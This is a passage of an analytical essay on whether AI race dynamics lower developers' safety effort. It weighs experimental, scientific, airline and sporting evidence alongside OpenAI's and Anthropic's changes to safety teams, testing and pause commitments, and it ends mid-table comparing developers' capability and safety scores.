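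The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time under a 60 percent maximum faced a 30 percent risk if they won. The risk was private, so one player's setback did not harm the other.

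Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent condition, which the researchers added later.

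The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses the researchers ran after these hypotheses had failed. They used regressions to predict 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The coefficients below are changes in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, so a coefficient of 0.61 multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

| Regression | Rival chose Unsafe last round | Each step ahead |
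|---|---|---|
| Without interactions | 0.86 (p < 0.001) | +0.11 (p < 0.1) |
| Without interactions, controlling for first-round choice | 0.83 (p < 0.001) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.64 (p = 0.001) | −0.24 (p = 0.11) |
| With interactions, controlling for first-round choice | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered mixed-effects model | 0.28 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

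A rival's Unsafe choice is the best predictor of Unsafe play in the first four regressions. In the preregistered model, its coefficient is less than half as large and narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. That model allows each pair its own overall tendency towards Unsafe play, so some of the apparent reaction to a rival may reflect lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

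The result for being ahead is much less robust. The coefficient is positive in the simpler regressions and negative in the others, and it is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the five. In that regression, the coefficient of −0.30 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding the relevant coefficients gives −0.08 if only the rival chose Unsafe, +0.17 if only the player did, and +0.21 if both did, though these sums don't come with margins of error. So players who had just chosen Safe were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were, but players who had just chosen Unsafe may have been more likely to choose it again.

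The rules of the game explain part of this. Each player moves one step per round, plus half a step if they choose Unsafe, so the player in front has always chosen Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to have played Unsafe more than losers, but the rules guarantee this in any race without a tie. The result illustrates selection but is not evidence that it occurs in real races.

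The effect of a lead is also hard to measure because people who often choose Unsafe will tend to be ahead, so being ahead can appear to go with carelessness even if a lead makes each person more careful. Controlling for a player's first choice removes some of the effect of this habit, and both times the coefficient moves in the negative direction. These shifts are consistent with a lead encouraging caution, but they are small.

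Players who were behind also had a good reason to choose Unsafe besides fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and earn the extra points without risk. For a player certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, one more Unsafe choice would add about 6.7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points, an expected loss of about 7 points for a gain of 1.4. A real developer that is behind may face a similar incentive if it thinks its own system will never be capable enough to cause a disaster, but not if a less capable system could still do great harm.

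Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. The model reproduces the broad differences between the three risk levels, even though none of the strategies depends on who is ahead. It is therefore better evidence that players copy each other than it is for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

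### Careful leaders in a race that careless developers win

Even if taking the lead makes every developer more careful, leaders can still be less careful than followers on average. Suppose a cautious developer has a safety level of 0.8 when ahead and 0.6 when behind, while a reckless one has 0.4 when ahead and 0.2 when behind. Taking the lead raises either developer's safety level by 0.2. But when the reckless developer leads, its safety level is 0.4, while the cautious follower's is 0.6.

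What a comparison across many such races would show depends on how often the reckless developer leads:

- If it leads half the time, leaders average 0.6 and followers 0.4.
- If it leads three quarters of the time, both average 0.5, and a lead seems to make no difference.
- If it leads 87.5 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, leaders average 0.45 and followers 0.55.

A comparison of leading and trailing AI companies at one date therefore can't show how a lead affects caution. Following one company as its lead grows or shrinks is better, so cases of leading developers pausing are useful evidence. How a company got its lead also matters. If it started early or had more money and talent, its lead may give it room for alignment work. If it got ahead by shortening its tests, it has already chosen speed over safety, and having a lead may or may not change that.

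A forecaster estimating the risk from the first dangerously capable system would need to know how careful the likely leaders are and how much more careful they would become with a larger lead.

### From paid participants to AI companies

The experiment is much weaker evidence about AI companies than about how people respond to a competitor in a simple game. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes of work. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent came from South Africa. A company's decision about safety involves managers, researchers, investors and lawyers, and may affect its reputation and its dealings with regulators for years.

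Players also knew more about their rivals than AI companies do. After every round, they saw what their rival had chosen and how much risk the rival had built up. AI companies can see when a competitor releases a model but usually can't see how much alignment work went into it. If people mostly respond to carelessness they can observe, the experiment may overstate how much companies copy each other. It could also understate the copying, because a company that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume they are being careless.

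*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites the experiment but cautions that whether such work applies to real development depends on the conditions it represents. The experiment lacked two conditions that are especially important here. Every pair faced the same competition for the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether a more intense race leads to more Unsafe play. And a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe from misaligned AI would also hurt the careless developer's rivals.

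The players also started level and were equally able, so the only way to get ahead was to take more risks. This leaves out leads that came from something other than carelessness, which seem most likely to make a developer careful. A better test would give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start of a few steps. Any difference between the two players' choices would then come from their positions in the race, not from the habits that put them there.

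## Has racing been shown to lower quality or safety in other fields?

If racing generally makes people careless, it should do so in fields that have been competitive for decades. But it has been difficult to measure whether competition lowers quality, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends new scholarship. Few fields have an objective score for how well researchers did their work. Even where one exists, the most competitive projects may turn out badly because they are hard rather than because researchers rushed.

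### Racing to publish the shape of a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Spending longer can improve both the crystal and the model. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, because most journals require this before publication.

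Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from this archive, each the first of its protein. They used four measures:

- Potential is the number of citations a structure should attract, as a percentile. Hill and Stein predicted it from facts that researchers would have known beforehand, such as the protein's type, the organism it comes from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction explains about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation percentiles.
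- Competition is whether a second team had already deposited a matching structure when the first team's came out.
- Speed is the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the longest step.
- Quality combines the resolution of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data the team had set aside, and the share of implausible bond angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so researchers can't inflate them.

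In Hill and Stein's model, the most valuable projects are the most rushed because they attract rivals, and a likely rival makes every extra month of work riskier. A scientist chooses a working time m to maximise e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × C. Here r is the rate at which delay reduces the value of the result, P is the project's potential, Q(m) is quality, which rises with time, and C is the share of the credit the scientist expects. Because P multiplies everything else, higher potential alone gives the scientist no reason to hurry.

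Scientists in the model also work faster when the first team gets a larger share of the credit, or when rivals tend to start at about the same time. These two conditions correspond to the two parts of race intensity. The penalty for losing doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations.

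The data mostly fit the model. About 6 percent of structures at the 10th percentile of potential were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile. The table shows how speed and quality differed in several comparisons.

| Comparison | Time from data to deposit | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| High versus low potential | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
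| High versus low potential, same lead researcher | 1.5 months shorter (not significant) | 0.5 lower |
| High versus low potential, beyond the difference found among researchers with less reason to race | over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins versus others, as a stand-in for competition | about 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| In an actual race versus not | 5 months shorter | 0.02 lower (not significant) |

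The second row compares projects led by the same researcher, to test for a selection effect. If the quality gap existed only because careless researchers preferred valuable projects, it would disappear in this comparison. It shrinks by about a quarter, so selection may explain some of it, but the same researcher still did worse work on the more valuable proteins.

### Researchers with less reason to race

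The third row uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that aimed to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They published about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other labs, so they had less to lose if somebody else published first. If valuable proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too.

The two kinds of lab produced work of about the same quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell in both, but much faster in the ordinary labs. The genomics groups also spent more time on higher-potential proteins, while the ordinary labs spent less. Subtracting the genomics groups' decline from the ordinary labs' decline leaves the 0.4 in the table. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative because the genomics groups may have raced a little too.

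Speed alone was a poor sign of carelessness. The genomics groups took 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the ordinary labs, largely because the genomics groups rarely wrote a paper to go with a structure.

The last row of the table is the weakest part of the case. Structures in actual races were finished sooner but weren't noticeably worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to researchers responding to the competition they expect, which is measured only noisily by whether a race happened. They therefore compared human proteins, which were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, with proteins from other species. This comparison is valid only if competition is the sole reason the two groups differ in quality. They checked that human proteins weren't larger or more complex, but they can't rule out every other difference.

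Hill and Stein avoided that problem with a survey experiment that assigned competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them that the chance of a rival team was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Those told a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Their score for six kinds of quality control, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower, so most of the time saved must have come from something other than skipping whole checks. The survey also covered researchers in other fields, with 8,237 responses in total, and the results were broadly similar. The projects were imaginary, but the effect was in the same direction as in the archive data.

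### The protein race and the common-cause argument

Multiplying the share of proteins that are valuable by the share that are badly solved underestimates how many are both, because labs race hardest to solve the most valuable proteins and rush that work the most. About 45 percent of the ordinary labs' structures miss a proposed threshold of fit for designing drugs around a protein's shape. If half of all proteins count as valuable, multiplying gives 22.5 percent. But if, for illustration, the failure rate were 55 percent among the valuable half and 35 percent among the rest, the correct answer would be 27.5 percent.

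The protein study's causal structure differs somewhat from the AI argument's. A protein's value causes the race, which lowers quality but doesn't make the protein more valuable. In the AI argument, racing is also supposed to increase capability. The study supports premise 2, but supports premise 1 only in the sense that competition brings results sooner.

Hill and Stein list three conditions under which racing would lower quality in other fields. Researchers must agree on which projects are valuable, losing must carry a real penalty, and quality must come from steady work. AI seems to meet the first two, but the third is less certain. If progress in alignment depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, a few extra months of work may add very little.

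Structural biologists once had an informal norm that ended these races early. If a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let it solve the structure without competition. In Hill and Stein's model, a team protected this way takes the socially best amount of time, much as a secure lead could let an AI developer slow down. But the norm became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

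The biggest difference from AI is that other scientists could repair the damage, whereas a rushed AI system that caused a catastrophe might leave nobody able to redo the work. Later deposits closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear and usually required a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

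### Are more profitable airlines safer?

The opposing case is that the leading developers have more money and so can afford to be careful. Data on airlines can test whether companies with more money are safer. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, analysed accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her main financial measure was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so that the cost of an accident couldn't produce a correlation. She also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, international and Alaskan flying, and the year.

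A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with an accident rate 7.4 percent lower. For a typical airline in the 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with its own average. So the result is hard to attribute to some airlines having managers who are better at both safety and profit.

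Rose also cites a study of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 by William Evans, whose estimates were nearly identical but less precise.

The link between profit and safety was weakest at the largest airlines. In the within-airline comparison, an extra percentage point of margin was associated with about 2.8 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 1.8 percent fewer at medium ones, and 0.7 percent fewer at the six largest, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The accident data are too sparse to show that these groups differ. Reports of less serious incidents do show a difference, but some airlines may report incidents more fully than others. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely and that these airlines may find it easier to raise money. If the leading AI developers can raise money as easily, a further increase in profit may do little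 to improve their safety.

In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their financial performance was either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, which announced the research. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal, and became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which it missed or beat that goal. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

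Rose and Madsen agree that unusually good years are safer but differ about unusually bad ones. This may be partly because Rose looked at the level of an airline's margin, while Madsen looked at its distance from a goal.

These studies compare airlines by profit, not by how hard they were competing. The closest they come to comparing different levels of competition is before and after the economic deregulation of US airlines in 1978, after which nine new carriers in Rose's sample entered scheduled interstate service. Her data show no increase in accident risk afterwards, which counts against the idea that more competition always makes an industry more dangerous. However, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to inspect airlines and penalise safety violations, so the result fits Carlsmith's suggestion that regulation can stop competition from pushing safety below a minimum. It is weaker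 evidence about AI developers, which choose many of their own safety standards.

Airline accidents are easy to count, and most have causes that an airline can control or influence, such as crew error or poor maintenance. Passengers can respond by switching airlines and insurers by charging more, which gives airlines a commercial reason to be safe. Even so, Savage writes in a chapter on airline competition that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that mainstream carriers differ little in how safe they are. An airline mostly endangers its own passengers and crew, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no dealings with the developer responsible. There would also be no long record of earlier AI catastrophes to learn from.

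### Risk-taking just behind the leader

Sporting tournaments show more directly how position in a race affects risk-taking. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero studied professionals competing for large rewards. An earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, identifies the sport as international weightlifting. Lifters must announce each weight before attempting it, so the researchers could measure the risk a lifter chose separately from whether the lift succeeded.

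Among weightlifters, risk-taking rose from first place down to about sixth, then fell towards the bottom of the ranking. As in Madsen's finding about airlines, people seem to have taken the most risk when a goal was within reach. The online AI race experiment had only two players, so it couldn't have distinguished a close follower from a distant one. If AI developers behaved like weightlifters, those with a realistic chance of catching the leader would be the most reckless.

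However, a failed lift mainly hurts the lifter, and lifters decide for themselves, while AI companies decide as organisations. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams, which are closer to AI companies in how they make decisions. It tested the prediction that competitors who are behind take more risks in the final stage because they have nothing to lose, and the data didn't support it.

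## Have leading AI developers cut safety work because of competition?

AI companies' own histories are more direct evidence of how they respond to competition than the behavior of protein labs and airlines, though messier. A change at a developer supports premise 2 only if it reduced alignment effort and competition was the reason. A developer can break a promise, shorten a test or close a team while doing as much alignment research as before. It can also cut alignment research for reasons unrelated to competition.

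Timing alone is very weak evidence that competition caused a developer to cut safety work. Competition has mostly intensified since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so almost anything a developer has done since then coincides with it. There has also been no calm period to show whether developers restore what they cut once the pressure eases. Testimony from staff is better evidence because they know what they asked for and didn't get, but they may be guessing at the reason, and people who leave in protest aren't a random sample. A company's own statement that it acted because of rivals is usually the best evidence available, but it isn't conclusive, because blaming competitors is more comfortable than giving most other explanations.

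### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI sets computing budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promise. Researchers can also request extra chips between quarterly budgets, but the sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. One said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

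How far OpenAI fell short depends on what the pledge meant. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Its pledge would be 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly, and the team would have received about 4 by the time it closed. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never told the team how to count, and that giving it 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth would also have fitted the wording. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team actually got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. On the most generous reading, this low share did not yet breach the pledge because most of the computing power could come in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team in the first.

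The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of chips. If OpenAI's computing power had grown fivefold, 20 percent of the original total would have been 4 percent of the new one.

This is good evidence that OpenAI gave alignment research less than it promised. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI cut alignment work, because Kahn's sources compare the team's allocation with the pledge, not with what the company's alignment researchers had before July 2023.

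The link to competition is even weaker. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. His account fits premise 2, since rivals give a company more reason to ship quickly. But a company without competitors would also want to sell products, and would also have to choose between customers and alignment researchers when chips were short. Kahn's reporting doesn't connect any refused request to what a competitor was doing.

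Internal politics could explain much of the shortfall instead. In November 2023 Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them said the shortage got worse afterwards, while another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, part of the shortfall came from a dispute specific to OpenAI, though competition may still have made chips scarce in the first place.

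### Closing a team and losing its people

OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. This could have been an improvement, because researchers who sit with the people training the models may have more influence than a separate team would. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

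But the kind of work also changed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising to keep raising the level of safety work. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe. They may have thought that researchers learn more from experiments on real models. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts roughly this shift, away from forward-looking research on catastrophic accidents, when competition is fierce. So even if the number of safety staff had stayed the same, effort on the problems most relevant to the misalignment factor could have fallen.

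Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. Schulman and Leike both joined Anthropic, a rival developer, so alignment effort across the industry fell by less than it did at OpenAI, if it fell at all.

Public criticism from this period probably understates how unhappy people were. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. All of Kahn's sources asked to remain anonymous.

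OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Despite the team's name, its closure is weak evidence of a cut to alignment research, because the team was small and OpenAI had described its job as helping employees and the public understand the company's mission. The company called the change a routine reorganisation, and only the timing connects it to competition.

### Shorter tests

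In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

Insiders named competition as the cause in this case, so it is better evidence of competition's effect than the dispute over chips. But less of the evidence concerns alignment. Many pre-release tests measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Shortening those tests reduces safety effort, but it reduces alignment effort only if the lost time would have been spent checking the model for unintended goals.

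A developer can also test less often because it has learned more about testing. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of capability tests from three months to six. In its public record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished one round three days late to improve the results, and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The change cut the number of rounds by up to half, but it could still have been an improvement if the extra time went into finding out what the models could really do.

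Automation can't speed up everything, however. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models give people dangerous help with biology. When it announced a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end (Anthropic, 2026). A race can therefore weaken testing even if nobody shortens a test, because a year-long study is less useful if the model it tests is out of date in six months. This trial was about misuse, but a slow study of how a model's goals develop would have the same problem.

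### What Anthropic used to promise

There is reasonable evidence that alignment research at OpenAI got too few resources, but little evidence that competition was the reason. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for changing its policy, but there is no good evidence that it now does less alignment research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a version of the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Under this version, Anthropic tested whether models had reached certain dangerous capabilities, each of which called for stronger safeguards. If the company could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was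 good enough.

That training pause depended on security against theft, not on alignment. Anthropic's promise most closely related to alignment was to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. In it, Anthropic would identify the main dangers from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

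A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and to press the US government to act.

### A promise that depends on the lead

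Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table also draws on a comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Version | Promise to hold back | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
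|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | May loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | May lower the required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards that Anthropic hasn't yet matched | No promise to delay if a rival is close and has weak safeguards |

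Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. The promises in the last row don't apply to models below that level.

If Anthropic had a significant lead, it would delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. That commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where the leader stops waiting once its rival draws level. The policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, which is the arrow from the lead to caution in the causal diagram.

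The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Developers keep their unreleased systems secret, so Anthropic will often lack this evidence even when it is ahead. The rule then allows it to continue. As in Fudenberg and Koh's game, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

The new policy does not require Anthropic to cut any alignment work. Williams and Freund conclude that the company did not lower any existing safeguard and weakened only its promises about future ones. Anthropic no longer commits to writing the affirmative case about misalignment, although it recommends that all developers make a similar argument. Stronger protection of model weights against state-backed thieves is also now a recommendation rather than a commitment.

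The company now promises to disclose more. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities and behaviour, including models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It also plans to systematically assess its models' alignment once they can greatly accelerate research.

A weaker promise could still lead to less safety work later. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, because staff had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. The replacement is a roadmap of nonbinding public goals. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of these goals, neither of them mainly about alignment. It had started ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards.

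Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. Such figures would let outsiders see whether alignment effort was rising or falling. The 2025 policy included a similar figure for security, which Anthropic expected to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

The change matters less if the old promise was never likely to make Anthropic pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, although they worry that breaking an explicit commitment would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a report. Anthropic can also still pause without the promise, as it stated in April 2026, and developers did pause some work later that year.

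### How much of the change was competition?

Anthropic describes the rewrite as "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic is directly stating that expected competition changed a safety policy. But it adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for future pressure and did not claim that a rival had already forced it to lower a safeguard.

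Anthropic also gave reasons in its announcement that don't obviously depend on rivals. The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, because tests could neither show that a model was safe nor prove that it was dangerous. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights currently unachievable.

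According to Williams and Freund, another justification was that the old rules discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This was no longer a remote problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold that would have required the affirmative case about misalignment. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. (It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for more capable models, so it did not simply avoid the subject.)

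A sole developer would have had the same ambiguous tests and the same trouble securing its weights, but it could have dealt with both by waiting, mainly at the cost of delayed revenue. For Anthropic, waiting also meant falling behind. Racing is also part of the political explanation, since Anthropic writes that policymakers had come to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth. Competition probably wasn't the only reason for the rewrite, but it is hard to see why the company would have dropped the pause commitment without it.

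Direct government pressure seems a less likely cause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports Anthropic's policy rewrite alongside the company's dispute with the Trump administration. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. If Anthropic had rewritten its policy to please the government, it would probably have given way on military use too. The dispute also illustrates the collective action problem, because within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

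### Other companies' promises

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI updated its own counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and determining that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

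The clause doesn't cut any safety work until OpenAI uses it. Its logic and that of Anthropic's footnote are close to Polborn's model, in which matching the most reckless rival adds no risk. But if each system can cause a catastrophe independently, a second unsafe system does add risk. A developer under pressure to release also has an incentive to underestimate how much risk its own system adds, as Williams and Freund warn about Anthropic's version.

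In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger limits. Only some of the four had cited competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* included an objection from the French developer Mistral that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, but no reply from any of the four companies.

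The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and Axios notes that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Readers can check its claim about Anthropic against the two policy texts. "Weakened or voided" may cover quite different changes at the other three companies. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore their pause commitments, but it does not ask this of OpenAI or Meta.

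Similar changes at four companies could mean that they were responding to the same competitive pressure, or that they were copying each other. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after its first version, and they worried that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI can't have copied its exception for rivals from that rewrite, because it added the exception earlier. But Anthropic had already broadened its own exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added one.

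Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, goes further and accuses companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's new policy does allow the company to go ahead with a model that poses significant risk in absolute terms, on the grounds that other developers' systems make much of the danger unavoidable. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and an outside trust must approve it, and the company must publish how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

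## Do the developers with the strongest AI do less for safety than the rest?

The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause also have the four best grades in the *AI Safety Index*. Four of the other five companies in the index have never published a safety framework of their own, so they had no such pledge to weaken. Counting weakened pledges is therefore a bad way to compare developers. The Future of Life Institute asks the same questions about every company in the index, and its grades suggest that the developers with the strongest AI do more for safety than the rest.

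### What the grades measure

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts grade the companies from A+ to F against fixed standards. Not every expert grades every domain, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A+ is 4.3, F is 0), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, and no newer edition seems to have come out by early December.

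Most of the evidence comes from public documents. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. These five companies also have the highest overall scores. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that taking part in its survey shows that companies care. It may, but it also raises their grades directly, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. Z.ai, for example, has no public plan for monitoring the models its own staff use, but it reported in the survey that it logs all internal use, checks the logs for unexpected behaviour by the AI, and monitors suspicious outputs live. Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek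 might do the same without the experts knowing. Still, not answering the survey doesn't always lower a company's score much, since Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 without answering and Z.ai scored 0.88 after answering.

Alignment effort counts for little in the overall score. Published safety research is one of four indicators of existential safety, so if the experts weighted the four equally, it would make up about 4 percent of the total. Governance and information sharing, which cover matters such as whistleblowing policies, a company's legal structure and whether it has signed voluntary agreements, together make up a third.

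### Nine companies in order

For capability, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index. The tests include long agent tasks, coding and difficult exam questions. (A test of whether models avoid making things up has a weight of 4 percent, so the index overlaps very slightly with safety.)

The capability scores below are for each company's best model. Most come from a copy of the index dated 7 June 2026 in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). That copy doesn't list Meta's model among its top entries, so Meta's rounded score comes from a copy made a week earlier, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Z.ai's best model is 14th and Mistral has no model in the top 14, so Mistral must be last of the nine companies.

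| Company | Capability score (rank) | Safety score (rank) | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.4 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 (2) | 2.28 (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 57.2 (3) | 2.01 (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 52 (6) | 1.32 (4) | 2 | 4 |
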